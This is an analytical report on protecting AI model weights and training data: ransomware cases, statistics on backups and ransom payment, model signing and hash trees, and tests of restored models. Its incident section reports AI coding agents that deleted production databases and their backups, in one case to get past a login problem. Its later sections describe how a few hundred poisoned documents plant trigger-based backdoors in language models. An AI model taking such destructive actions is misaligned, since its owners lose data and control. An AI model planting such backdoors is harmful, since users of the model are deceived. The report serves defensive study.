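The Codefinger attacks used a security feature of Amazon S3 against its users. Halcyon's *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025) reports two victims, and SC Media's *AWS S3 buckets subjected to Codefinger encryption attacks* describes both as software developers that build on AWS. Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, says neither was a customer at the time.

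The attackers used stolen or accidentally published AWS access keys that could read and write the victims' files, so they did not need malware or a flaw in AWS. S3 lets customers encrypt files with their own encryption key, which AWS does not keep. The attackers used this feature to encrypt the victims' files with a key of their own. AWS's logs retained only a fingerprint of that key, which is not enough to reconstruct it. The attackers also set the files to be deleted within seven days to pressure the victims.

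Halcyon states that recovery is impossible without the attackers' key. This is true of the encrypted files, but a victim may have other copies. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's alert *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025) says that victims could restore their data if they had turned on S3 versioning, which keeps the readable file as an earlier version.

Versioning alone is a weak defence against an intruder who has permission to delete old versions. Object Lock prevents their deletion until the lock expires. If one of the developers had stored a model's weights with a 77-day lock a week before the attack, the readable version would have stayed locked for another 70 days, well past the attackers' deadline.

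Halcyon does not say whether either victim had versioning, locks or separate backups, or whether either paid. Its report also seems to conflict with SC Media's on whether the victims could still use their accounts. SC Media reports that the attackers shut them out, while Halcyon reports a ransom note warning them not to change the account's permissions, which makes sense only if they still could. The difference affects recovery, because a victim who cannot log in needs help from AWS to reach even an intact locked copy.

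### Theft of models

In June 2026 a claim emerged that someone had stolen AI models from the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk. No backup would have prevented such a theft, because locking files against changes does not restrict who can read them.

A claim of theft is also harder to check than a claim of encryption. An owner can see at once that files no longer open, but finding out whether someone copied them means searching access logs, which may be incomplete. An attacker's word is poor evidence, and JADEPUFFER's comment about having copied the databases is unsupported. The evidence is stronger in the Storm-0501 case because Microsoft's investigators traced the copying themselves.

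### Deletions by AI coding agents

AI agents have also destroyed production data without any attacker. In early 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course website DataTalks.Club, described how the coding agent Claude Code deleted the site's database on AWS. Grigorev had asked it to help move a different site, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS using Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources according to a written record of what exists. The two sites shared one Terraform setup, and when the agent tried to remove some duplicates, the record it used also covered the live course site. The agent deleted the database and its automatic snapshots, which held two and a half years of students' work. AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see, and the site had its data back after about a day.

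Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, reported a similar loss in April 2026. A coding agent ran into a login problem while working on a test system and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The volume held the production database. Railway stored the backups on the same volume, so the request deleted them too. Railway later recovered the data.

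Both accounts come from people who had given an agent access to their systems and had reasons to present the accident in a particular way. But they agree that the backups belonged to the resource they were meant to protect, so anyone allowed to delete the resource could delete the backups in the same step. An agent can make this mistake with a model registry as easily as with a database. A copy in a separate account where the agent had no login would have survived both accidents, as would a copy under a compliance-mode lock.

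Grigorev and Crane both got their data back because the provider happened to still have something to restore it from. They could not have known in advance that it would. Neither case involved model weights or training data.

### How often locks hold

Case reports cannot show how often immutability locks hold, because nobody knows how many attackers have tried to break one. Storm-0501 is the only attack here whose reporting mentions immutability policies, and Microsoft does not say how many held or how many the intruder deleted.

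| Case | Immutable storage on record | Recovery on record |
|---|---|---|
| JADEPUFFER, June 2026 | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| ENCFORGE, July 2026 | None mentioned | Probably none needed |
| Storm-0501 | Yes; some policies held and the intruder deleted others | Some data survived; no word on restoring it |
| Codefinger | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| DataTalks.Club | None mentioned | Full, with AWS's help |
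| PocketOS | None mentioned | Yes, with Railway's help |

The sample is also skewed, in ways that may partly cancel out. A company that quickly restores its files from a locked copy has little reason to tell anyone, so successes probably go unreported. Security firms tend to publish attacks that are new or alarming, and to leave out details that would identify a client. Those details often include the ones that matter most here: whether the owner had locked the policy, how long the lock had left to run, who could close the account, and whether anyone had practised a restore.

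None of these cases involves tampering. This is only weak evidence that tampering is rare, because an extortionist has to announce the attack to collect money, whereas someone who plants a backdoor in a model's weights wants the owner to notice nothing. Without such cases, owners cannot use these reports to estimate how long tampering goes undetected, which is the number they most need when choosing a retention period.

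## What police records and surveys show about backups

Police records and surveys each cover hundreds or thousands of attacks, so researchers can use them to compare victims with and without working backups. In the Dutch police records, which are the most detailed, victims who could fully restore their data paid ransoms much less often than the rest. The difference is probably due partly to the backups and partly to other strengths of the companies that had them.

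### Backups and payment in the Netherlands

Tom Meurs, a researcher at the University of Twente, spent four years working with the cybercrime teams of the Dutch police. *Ransomware Economics* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) combined 525 ransomware reports to the police with 116 cases from a company that helps victims respond to attacks. Removing failed attacks, attacks on individuals and duplicates left 481 attacks on organisations from 2019 to 2022. The victims were mostly small, with a median annual revenue of €6.7 million.

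The response company's cases give some idea of which victims the police records miss. Of its 55 Dutch clients, 34 had also gone to the police. Its clients paid the ransom in 52% of cases, compared with 21% for victims known only to the police.

The researchers could establish what 430 of the victims paid, if anything. Of these, 121 (28%) paid a ransom. For 391 of them, the records also described the state of the backups after the attack:

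| Backups after the attack | Victims | Paid a ransom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 27% |
| Some, but none recoverable | 78 | 58% |
| Partly recoverable | 87 | 28% |
| Fully recoverable | 122 | 11% |

Of the 287 victims with backups, 165 (57%) could not fully restore from them. Victims whose backups failed completely paid the ransom about twice as often as victims with no backups. The failed backups probably did not cause this difference. Meurs and colleagues suggest that companies whose data is worth a ransom are also more likely to make backups.

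### What "27.4 times" means

Most victims pay nothing, so the average payment combines two decisions, which the researchers separated with a "hurdle" model. The first step estimates whether a victim pays, and the second estimates how much those who pay give. Both steps adjust for the year, insurance, revenue, backups, data theft and use of the response company.

In the first step, fully recoverable backups have a coefficient of −3.31 compared with no backups. The scale is logarithmic, so the odds of paying (the chance of paying divided by the chance of not paying) are e^3.31, or 27.4, times lower with such backups. The University of Twente's announcement applied this ratio to the chance of paying instead, saying that organisations with recoverable backups were up to "27.4 times less likely to pay".

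If a victim without backups has a 27% chance of paying, the odds are 27/73, or 0.37. Dividing by 27.4 gives odds of 0.0135, or a 1.3% chance, so backups make this victim about 20 times less likely to pay. For a victim with an 80% chance of paying without backups, the same calculation gives 13%, a chance only about six times lower.

The raw difference is much smaller. In the table, 27% of victims without backups paid, compared with 11% of those with fully recoverable ones, a ratio of 2.5 (or about 3 in odds). The gap between this odds ratio and the model's 27 probably has to do with the response company, whose clients had about 24 times the odds of paying in the same model. If those clients had working backups more often than other victims, the two effects would partly cancel in the raw figures. The paper does not report how much the two groups overlap, so readers cannot check this.

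The estimate is also imprecise because only 13 victims with fully recoverable backups paid. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 90. It is safe to conclude that victims with working backups paid less often, but the figure of 27.4 is much less certain.

#### Why this doesn't prove cause

Companies were not assigned backups at random, and those that keep working backups probably also have spare machines, separated networks and staff who can rebuild a server. All of these reduce the need to pay a ransom, and the model includes none of them. Attackers also differ in skill, and those who can find and destroy backups may do more damage elsewhere.

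The records' descriptions of the backups may also partly reflect whether the victim paid. A victim who pays and receives a working key may never find out whether the backups would have restored everything, whereas one who refuses has to try them. Because the police files were sensitive, one researcher classified all the cases, so there was no second independent reading to compare.

An earlier analysis by Meurs, Junger and colleagues, in *Ransomware*, also linked recoverable backups to less payment. It used 353 attacks from the same police files over nearly the same years, so it adds little independent support. The best reason to think that backups have an effect is that attackers hunt for them, which they would have little reason to do if destroying backups did not bring in more money.

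#### A misleading figure in the press

Computer Weekly's *Dutch police disrupt half of ransomware operations, finds embedded PHD student* quotes Meurs as saying that about five in 100 organisations had working backup recovery and that the other 95% paid. Both figures conflict with his own data, in which 31% of the 391 victims in the table could fully restore their data and only 28% of all victims paid. Meurs may have had a narrower group in mind. The article also reports that insured companies paid 2.7 times as *often*, when the study found that they paid about 2.7 times as *much*, so the reporter may have misunderstood the other figures too.

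### Stolen data and the size of the ransom

Backups don't stop an attacker from threatening to publish stolen data. In the Dutch records, 40% of victims with confirmed data theft paid, against 25% of the others. Yet in the two-step model, theft had no statistically significant effect on whether victims paid. It did affect the amount, and victims of theft who paid handed over 4.4 times as much as other payers. (The paper's abstract and the university's announcement give 5.5, but the published coefficient works out to 4.4.)

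The two results are compatible because theft was not the only difference between the groups. As an invented example, suppose the response company's clients pay 50% of the time and everyone else pays 20% of the time, whether or not the attacker steals data. If 60% of theft victims are clients but only 15% of other victims are, then 38% of theft victims will pay, compared with 25% of the others. Theft would appear to cause payment even though it affected no one's decision. Adjusting for use of the response company can therefore remove most of the gap.

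The subject is easy to get wrong. In *Who pays, and why*, The Record first reported that data theft made victims more likely to pay the ransom, then published a correction.

However, the study does not rule out an effect of theft on the decision to pay. Its estimate is consistent with anything from a moderate reduction in the odds of paying to almost a tripling, a range that includes the raw gap, a doubling of the odds. The researchers also counted a theft only if network logs showed unusually large uploads or the victim's data appeared on a leak site. A victim who paid because of a false claim of theft therefore counts as a case without theft, which would understate the threat's effect on payment.

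The 13 victims who paid despite having fully recoverable backups paid €1.5 million on average, compared with €51,000 for those without backups. Some may have paid to keep stolen data private or to recover sooner, but the paper gives no reasons. The backups probably didn't raise the ransoms, because they had no significant effect on the amount paid once the model adjusted for revenue, data theft and other factors.

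### Negotiation and the results of paying

In *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025) studied the same 481 attacks again and divided each into six stages, from the attacker's willingness to negotiate to events after payment. Victims with fully recoverable backups were less likely to negotiate, receive a discount or pay. The researchers describe these results as associations, not causal effects.

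In this analysis, partly recoverable backups made no significant difference to whether victims paid, although in the 2023 model they cut the odds of payment by more than half. One possible reason is that the 2025 model also adjusts for whether the victim negotiated. Backups help victims avoid paying partly by allowing them to refuse to negotiate, so this adjustment hides some of the benefit. However, the raw figures also show that victims who could restore only part of their data paid about as often as those with no backups. A company that recovers its model weights but not the tokenizer might be in a similar position.

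The 2025 paper also analyses 237 negotiation transcripts from ransomware.live, involving 23 ransomware groups. No victim paid in exchanges of ten messages or fewer, while about 45% paid in those with more than 100. Some negotiations may be long partly because the victim decided to pay, since the two sides then have to arrange the payment and the delivery of the key. The researchers did not record the state of these victims' backups, so the transcripts cannot confirm the finding about backups.

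Paying worked for most victims in the police and response-company records. Of the 119 who paid (two fewer than in the 2023 paper), three never received a key and eight received one that was late, faulty or only partly effective. Some keys worked only on certain file types, which would be a serious problem for a model stored in several formats. Nine victims faced further demands after paying, and almost all of them were in a weak position because they had no usable backups.

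Restoring carried a risk as well. Two victims suffered a second infection within days because they restored their backups before fully cleaning their systems.

### The Sophos surveys

Sophos, which sells security software and monitoring services, has commissioned a survey of ransomware victims every year since 2020. *The impact of compromised backups on ransomware outcomes* (Adam, 2024) analysed answers from 2,974 IT and security staff whose organisations had suffered an attack in the previous year. Of these, 94% said that the attackers had tried to compromise their backups, and 57% of the attempts succeeded. Among victims whose data was encrypted, 67% of those with compromised backups paid the ransom, compared with 36% of those whose backups were not compromised.

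This is close to what an owner of immutable backups would want to know, because a lock is meant to prevent this kind of damage. But it has the same weakness as the Dutch comparison. Organisations with compromised backups were also more likely to have had their data encrypted (85% against 52%), which Adam takes as a possible sign of weaker defences overall.

The newest global round is Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026). The research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 2,158 victims in 17 countries between January and March 2026, all at organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees. It asked the 1,214 whose data had been encrypted, "How did your organization get the data back?" They could choose more than one answer:

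| Survey year | Used backups | Paid and got data back |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 56% | 26% |
| 2021 | 57% | 32% |
| 2022 | 73% | 46% |
| 2023 | 70% | 46% |
| 2024 | 68% | 56% |
| 2025 | 54% | 49% |
| 2026 | 66% | 48% |

In the table, backup use and payment both rose sharply between 2020 and 2022, and in 2026 backup use rose by 12 points while payment barely changed. If backups were the main influence on payment, payment should tend to fall when backup use rises. One reason it doesn't is that many victims both use backups and pay. In 2026 at least 14% must have done both, because the two shares add up to 114%.

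The national figures are just as mixed. According to Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in the UK 2026* (2026), backup use in Britain doubled in a year from 39% to 78%, while ransom payments fell from 54% to 18%. In Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in the U.S. 2026* (2026), backup use rose from 43% to 60%, but ransom payments also rose, from 53% to 56%. Swings as large as the British ones are probably partly due to a different set of respondents each year.

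Large companies look much like the rest on this point. *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million* (Pogorelec, December 2026) reported that in Sophos's enterprise survey, about two-thirds of those whose data was encrypted used backups and just over half paid the ransom.

The question about getting data back also doesn't measure how much data was recovered. A respondent who restored one server from a backup and lost ten others could truthfully answer "we used backups". The answers don't show how many victims had backups that failed either, which is the most useful information in the Dutch records.

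### Veeam's 90% and 28%

Veeam, which sells backup software, published its *Data Trust and Resilience Report 2026* in April 2026. The report draws on a survey of more than 900 security leaders and other senior staff. It found that 90% of organisations were confident that they could recover from a cyber incident, but only 28% of ransomware victims fully recovered their data.

The 90% covers everyone in the survey, including organisations that had not been attacked, while the 28% covers only those that had lost access to data in a ransomware attack in the past year. Veeam doesn't report how confident these victims were beforehand, so the figures cannot show that most of them were wrong.

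The two questions also measured different things, the first recovery within a target time and the second recovery of all the data. A company that restored 98% of its files within its two-day target would have been right to be confident, but would not have counted towards the 28%. The report acknowledges that the measures are not identical, but still treats the gap between them as its main finding.

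Veeam (2026) adds in a press release that victims recovered 72% of the affected data on average. This is consistent with Sophos's finding that only 2% of victims got nothing back, since most victims could have recovered some but not all of their data. Tech Edition (2025) reported that in Veeam's previous survey, which covered 1,300 organisations, only 10% of those attacked recovered more than 90% of their data. The rise from 10% to 28% in a year, despite a stricter definition of success, more likely reflects a change in the questions or respondents than a real improvement.

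A company that sells backups benefits if readers conclude that their own backups are inadequate, and setting the 90% beside the 28% encourages that conclusion. Sophos has a different incentive because it sells a service that detects intruders before they reach the backups. Adam's article recommends this kind of detection, then describes the service. Using an outside research firm makes invented answers unlikely, but the sponsor can still influence which questions the firm asks and which results make the headlines. The Dutch researchers had no product to sell, which is one reason to give their work more weight, even though their data ends in 2022.

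### Immutable backups and AI models in the data

None of these datasets separates immutable backups from ordinary ones. The Dutch records classify backups by whether they worked, not by how they were stored. The closest evidence in those records comes from seven victims who were attacked a second time and did not pay. At least two of them had improved their backups after the first attack, with changes that included immutable copies, and they recovered quickly. Two cases are too few to establish a rate.

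Veeam's survey mentions immutable storage only as a spending priority. Among organisations whose security budgets had grown, 38% named it as a top priority, compared with 11% of the others. After ransomware attacks, 40% of the organisations with growing budgets fully recovered their data, compared with 16% of the others. Immutable storage may not explain this difference, because many of those organisations may not have installed it yet and they were also spending more on other things. Veeam describes the link between budgets and recovery as a correlation.

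Immutable backups would also have helped only some of the 165 Dutch victims whose backups were inadequate. In the 2025 paper, Meurs and colleagues list four possible causes: attackers destroyed the backups, the backups were misconfigured or corrupt, they were out of date, or the data took too long to transfer. Immutability addresses only the first. The records don't show how common each cause was, so they can't be used to estimate how many victims it would have helped. The researchers also cite an industry study in which offsite backups failed more often than other kinds, possibly because they are harder to maintain. Keeping a copy of a model out of an intruder's reach may therefore make it more likely that nobody notices when backups stop working.

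No dataset separates model artifacts from other files. In Veeam's survey, 43% of respondents said that the adoption of AI tools was outpacing their ability to secure data and models, but Veeam reports no figures on whether anyone had backed up or restored a model. The link between full recovery and refusing to pay probably holds for AI companies, since a working copy of the weights removes the need for a decryption key. The payment rates are less likely to apply. A company whose main asset is a secret set of weights has more to lose from publication than a typical Dutch firm with revenue of a few million euros, so theft could put more pressure on it to pay.

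All of these figures also measure recovery by whether a company got its data back, so a company that restored a tampered model would count as fully recovered.

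## Testing whether a restored model can be trusted

Hashes can show almost beyond doubt that restored files match the backed-up files. Finding out whether the model was sound when the backup ran is much harder, and no known test can rule out a backdoor whose trigger the owner doesn't know. Some researchers therefore want owners to test a restored model's behaviour as well as check its files. This is good advice, although the experiments supporting it show less than their headline figures suggest.

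### Comparing files with a locked manifest

Manifests usually record a SHA-256 hash for each file. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if every hash matches, the restored files are almost certainly identical to the ones the manifest describes.

An intruder can get around this check by replacing the manifest as well. Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, tested such tricks on a small Python library that saves a manifest beside each model and checks both before loading the model. Dhekne tried eight kinds of interference. The library rejected four, including a changed model with its old manifest and a manifest signed with an unknown key. It accepted the other four, as Dhekne had predicted:

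| Interference that passed the check | What would prevent it |
|---|---|
| Replacing both the model and its unsigned manifest | A locked or signed manifest |
| Editing the model's description in an unsigned manifest | A locked or signed manifest |
| Replacing both and signing with the secret key that signer and checker share | A locked manifest, or a signature that the checker cannot forge |
| Putting back an older model with its own valid signed manifest | A protected record of which version is current |

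If the owner locks the manifest in S3, the restore program must request it by its version ID, like any other locked file.

Locks and signatures do not stop an intruder from replacing a current model with an older one. Suppose an insurer withdraws version 9 of its claims model because it reveals claimants' personal details, and replaces it with version 10. An intruder who can write to the production system puts version 9 back, along with its manifest. Every hash and signature is valid because version 9 is a genuine model. To detect the switch, the insurer needs a record that version 10 is current, stored where the intruder cannot change it.

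In Dhekne's measurements, checking a file took about 3.3 seconds per gigabyte. At that speed, checking a 140-gigabyte weights file takes nearly eight minutes, while transferring it over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes about two. The checking time hardly matters in a recovery that takes days, but it could matter to a company that wants to check the model every time a server loads it.

### What a signature adds

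A signature shows who approved a manifest. Modelstamp's optional signature uses a shared secret key, so every server that can check a model can also forge a signature for one. With a public-key signature, the signer keeps a private key, and everyone else uses a matching public key that can check signatures but not make them. An intruder who takes over the restore server then can't use the key stored there to sign an altered model. The intruder could still replace the public key, so the owner should keep a locked copy of that too.

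The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has published a standard for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the signature as a separate file that lists everything in the model with its hash and carries one signature over the whole list. The list can include weights, tokenizers, configuration files and datasets. A signer can use a company certificate, a plain key pair or Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to the signer's login identity and records it in a log.

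One signature over the whole list of files is better than one per file, according to CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is an industry group that works on AI supply chain security. If an engineer restores version 12's weights with version 11's tokenizer, each file could have its own valid signature, yet the model might produce gibberish. A signed list for version 12 would expose the mismatch.

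CoSAI advises developers to sign a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its publication. The same advice applies to backups, because a backup program that creates and signs the manifest will also sign any change an intruder has already made. A training job that signs its own output leaves much less time for such a change. CoSAI also recommends checking the signature immediately before loading the model, since a file can change after an earlier check.

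Model signing is used mainly to protect people who download models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the signing software in April 2025, two months before the written specification. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF has worked with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. This saves publishers work, but the signature covers only the file as uploaded. A company can run the same software on private models before backing them up.

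A backdoored model can carry a valid signature. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not by itself guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It suggests that developers also sign statements about a model, such as its score on a particular test. If a test result is signed and locked, the owner of a backup can compare the restored model with it. But the owner still has to trust the signer, because staff who are authorised to sign models can also sign sabotaged ones. In one case of insider sabotage, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with its models.

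### Locating a change with a hash tree

A single hash can reveal that a 140-gigabyte file has changed, but a hash tree, or Merkle tree, can also reveal where. To build the tree, a program splits the file into blocks and hashes each block. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until one hash, the root, remains. A change to any block changes every hash on the path from that block to the root.

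To find an altered block, the owner compares the restored file's hash tree with the original's. If the roots differ, the owner compares the two hashes below each root, follows the one that differs, and repeats this down to the altered block. A 140-gigabyte file has about 17 million blocks of 8,192 bytes, but finding a single altered one takes only about 25 steps. The original tree takes up about 1.1 gigabytes, less than 1% of the file's size.

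#### Speed on graphics processors

A tree also makes hashing faster, because the blocks are independent and a graphics processor (GPU) can hash thousands at once. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) used this to check models inside GPU memory. Their largest test model, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion weights and takes up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor. Their fastest design was 11 to 269 times faster, depending on the model and hash function.

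The figure of 269 is for SHA-3, which CPUs compute slowly. Many CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256, and the same GPU was at most 30 times faster at computing it. The CPU in the comparison hashed each file from beginning to end, despite having 64 cores, and would probably have been much faster if it had also used a hash tree.

The other overheads were small. Signing took about 9 milliseconds with one hash for the whole model and up to 38 milliseconds with one for each layer. Even for the model with the most layers, 932, the signed record added 0.11% to the storage. Sentry can also check training data as it loads. With small batches, checking took 13% of the loading time for a set of images and 5% for a set of texts, compared with 41% and 76% on the ordinary processor.

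Sentry hashes a model after loading it, so an intruder can't swap the file between the check and the load. But this is too late for formats such as Python's pickle, which can run hidden code while the file loads. Modelstamp therefore checks the file before loading it, and owners should do the same with restored pickle files. Either order is reasonable for safetensors, a format designed to hold weights without any code.

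#### Naming the altered layer

In *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity*, Ali and Cassioli (2026) gave each tensor (a named array of numbers, such as the weights of one layer) its own hash. A failed check then shows which tensor changed, which is more useful to an engineer than a block number. In 24 trials they changed one byte of a model, and their program identified the correct tensor every time. With an ordinary Merkle tree using one-megabyte blocks, an engineer would still have had to inspect about 40 of the 80 tensors in their largest model.

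Their tree took 3.3 to 5.7 times as long to build as the ordinary one, though less than 20 milliseconds. For tables of data, where they hashed every cell separately, building the tree took 4 to 30 times as long. All their test files were smaller than two megabytes, so the build time for a large model is uncertain.

The root hash is enough to detect a change, but locating the change requires an authentic copy of the original model, or at least of its hash tree. Ali and Cassioli publish the root on a blockchain and fetch the original from a public file-sharing network, but an owner with a locked backup already has the original. Ali and Cassioli concede that a signed list with one hash per tensor would locate a single change equally well, so most owners probably don't need the tree.

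Owners can restore the whole locked copy without locating what changed, but they need to locate the change to judge the damage that an altered file has already done. If a company has trained a model on a partner's dataset and later finds that its copy differs from the partner's original, it needs to know whether two labels are wrong or several thousand, because two might need only minor retraining.

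### Min and Kwak's tests of restored models

Min and Kwak (2026), in *Rethinking Ransomware Protection Targets for AI Systems*, argue that matching files are not enough reason to put a restored model back into service. They propose loading the model in an isolated environment, giving it a small fixed set of inputs, and comparing its outputs with those of a trusted version. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the model stays out of service. They tried this idea in four experiments:

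| Model | Change | Test inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | Noise in about 30% of the weights, or a shift towards one category | 32 images | Outputs collapsed or leaned heavily towards that category |
| TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights | Noise in 0.1% to 1% of the weights | Five unfinished sentences | Predictions collapsed |
| Mistral 7B, a language model | None to the model; they added text to prompts telling it to ignore its rules | 20 prompts | The model refused every harmless request but passed the test |
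| A small image classifier | A backdoor from poisoned training data | 150 clean images, and others with the trigger | The test flagged every image with the trigger |

The Mistral experiment shows how a faulty model can pass a test, though it has little to do with backups because nobody altered or restored a file. The added text raised the share of improper requests that the model refused from 50% to 87.5%, but it also made the model refuse every proper request. The model passed because the test counted only refusals of improper requests.

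#### Noise in TinyLlama

Min and Kwak tested TinyLlama with sentences such as "The capital of France is" and measured perplexity, which is low when a language model predicts text well. They set the threshold at twice the normal value. Adding noise to the weights raised perplexity by a factor of several hundred thousand. Even noise in 0.1% of the weights, about a million, ruined the model.

Min and Kwak contrast their test with ordinary "file-based" recovery, which they say would have approved the damaged model. But the file check in their experiment tested only whether the file had the right structure and loaded. Changing a single weight changes the file's hash, so comparing the hash with a trusted manifest would have revealed the damage without running the model. The same applies to the two ResNet-18 tests.

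The result is still a good reason not to rely on a loading test. The ENCFORGE ransomware encrypts only parts of each file, so a damaged weights file might still load, depending on which parts are encrypted. The owner would probably find out soon anyway, because a model in that state outputs nonsense in response to every question.

#### The backdoor in the image classifier

The last experiment is more relevant, because the backdoor was in the model from the start, so no hash could have exposed it. Min and Kwak used CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained one network on the clean collection and an identical one on a poisoned version, in which some photographs of cars had a three-by-three-pixel red square in the bottom right corner and the label "bird".

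The backdoored network classified 67.33% of the 150 clean images correctly, and it labelled every car with the red square a bird. Min and Kwak then measured how far its outputs differed from those of the clean network, using a quantity called Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The average was 0.024 for clean images and 0.627 for images with the square. They set the threshold at the average for clean images plus three standard deviations:

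0.0240 + 3 × 0.0253 ≈ 0.0998

All the images with the square exceeded this threshold, for a reported detection rate of 100%. One of the 150 clean images also exceeded it, for a reported false-alarm rate of 0.67%.

Min and Kwak could test images with the red square because they had chosen the trigger themselves. A company that restores a backdoored model doesn't know whether the trigger is a red square, a phrase or something else. It would therefore have to test only clean images, for which the average difference is 0.024, and the model would pass.

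The model could not have failed on clean images. The proposed test compares the average difference with a threshold, which Min and Kwak set at the average plus three standard deviations of the same 150 differences. The average can never exceed that threshold, so any model would pass a test set up this way.

The 0.67% is the share of clean images that the test flagged in a *backdoored* model, so it isn't a false-alarm rate in the usual sense either. That would be the share of sound models that the test rejected. Min and Kwak could have measured it by training several clean networks from different random starting points and comparing them with one another. The normal variation between those networks would also have given them a proper threshold.

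#### Where behaviour tests are useful

A more basic difficulty is that the test needs a trusted model for comparison, and an owner who still has one can restore it instead. The owner can avoid this problem by recording the trusted model's outputs in advance and locking them beside the weights, since they take up very little space. Min and Kwak acknowledge that their method assumes nobody has tampered with the test inputs, which is a reason to lock those too.

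Recorded outputs are most useful when hashes cannot match or don't cover the problem. Converting a restored model to another format or compressing it changes every hash, even when engineers do the work correctly. The files can also match while the software that runs them has changed. Dhekne designed Modelstamp partly for this situation. It records the versions of the libraries that a model depends on, and in 14 trials it reported the relevant changes and ignored the irrelevant ones. Comparing the model's outputs with the recorded ones can then show whether its answers have changed, which version numbers alone cannot.

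Such a test would also catch ordinary recovery mistakes, like loading the wrong tokenizer or forgetting an adapter. Min and Kwak put the computing cost at less than a cent. Five unfinished sentences would expose a total collapse, but they are too few for this purpose. For classifiers, Min and Kwak suggest 10 to 50 examples per category.

Min and Kwak are right, though, that a faithful copy of a bad model is still bad. Comparing against recorded outputs doesn't solve this problem, because if the model already had a backdoor when the owner recorded its outputs, the restored model will still match them.

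### Backdoors older than the backup

An attacker needs to change very little training data to plant a backdoor. Researchers mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how little (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (pieces of words). A successfully poisoned model writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish.

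Souly and colleagues found that whether a backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned documents in the training data. A backdoor planted with 250 documents worked in every model from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A backdoor planted with 100 documents did not work. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison.

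For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. This is roughly two megabytes of text in a terabyte, so an owner who watches the size of each backup would not notice it. The dataset's hash would change, but it also changes whenever anyone adds legitimate data.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a fairly harmless effect, because they could measure it during training. They found a similar pattern with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Their largest model is small by current standards, so the number of poisoned samples needed for a leading model could be different.

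A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it by guessing. The models that learned to switch to German did so in response to the exact trigger and rarely did so for similar phrases. If the trigger is one word from a vocabulary of 50,000, a tester running 1,000 tests per second can try every word in under a minute. If it is a sequence of three words, there are 125 trillion possibilities, which would take about 4,000 years to test at that speed. The tester also has to recognise the bad behaviour, which is easy if the model outputs gibberish but not if it writes code with a subtle flaw.

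Continuing to train on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues did this for at least 1,700 more steps, the German backdoor weakened slowly, and at different rates depending on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. A later version of a model may therefore behave better than an earlier one even though both were trained on the same poisoned data.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint can also fail if the owner resumes training on poisoned data. Suppose 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly through a dataset, and the owner goes back to a checkpoint from 40% of the way through training. The model has trained on about 100 of them and may show no sign of a backdoor. But if training resumes on the same dataset, the model will train on the other 150. The owner therefore needs a clean version of the data as well as a checkpoint that appears clean.

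### Searching for the last clean dataset

An owner who keeps a series of locked dataset versions can look for the version in which poisoned data first appeared. Suppose the insurer adds recently settled claims to its fine-tuning data every week and locks each complete version for 197 days. In week 26, an auditor notices that the model has approved several doubtful claims, all of which contain the phrase "storm ledger reference". When the auditor adds the phrase to some claims that the model had rejected, the model approves them.

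The insurer now knows the trigger phrase. If the data is ordinary text, the insurer can search all 26 versions for the phrase in a few minutes. If the data is scanned letters that a text search can't read, the insurer can fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on an old version and test whether the phrase works on that model.

It doesn't have to do this for every version. If each version after the first bad one is also bad, the insurer can start in the middle and halve the range each time:

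| Run | Dataset version | Effect of the phrase | Where the first bad version must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | None | 14 to 26 |
| 2 | 20 | Model approves the claim | 14 to 20 |
| 3 | 17 | Model approves the claim | 14 to 17 |
| 4 | 15 | None | 16 or 17 |
| 5 | 16 | None | 17 |

Five runs are enough to identify version 17 as the first bad one, whereas checking every version in order could take 25. A series of N versions needs about log₂ N runs, so 1,000 versions would need about ten. Five fine-tuning runs are affordable, but few owners could afford to train a large model from scratch five times.

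#### How the search can go wrong

The test detects only a working backdoor, so version 16 could contain 100 poisoned claims and still pass. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few to create a backdoor. If the insurer returned to version 16 and the attacker added more poisoned claims, the backdoor would come back. The insurer should therefore use the search to learn what the poisoned claims look like and look for similar ones in the earlier versions.

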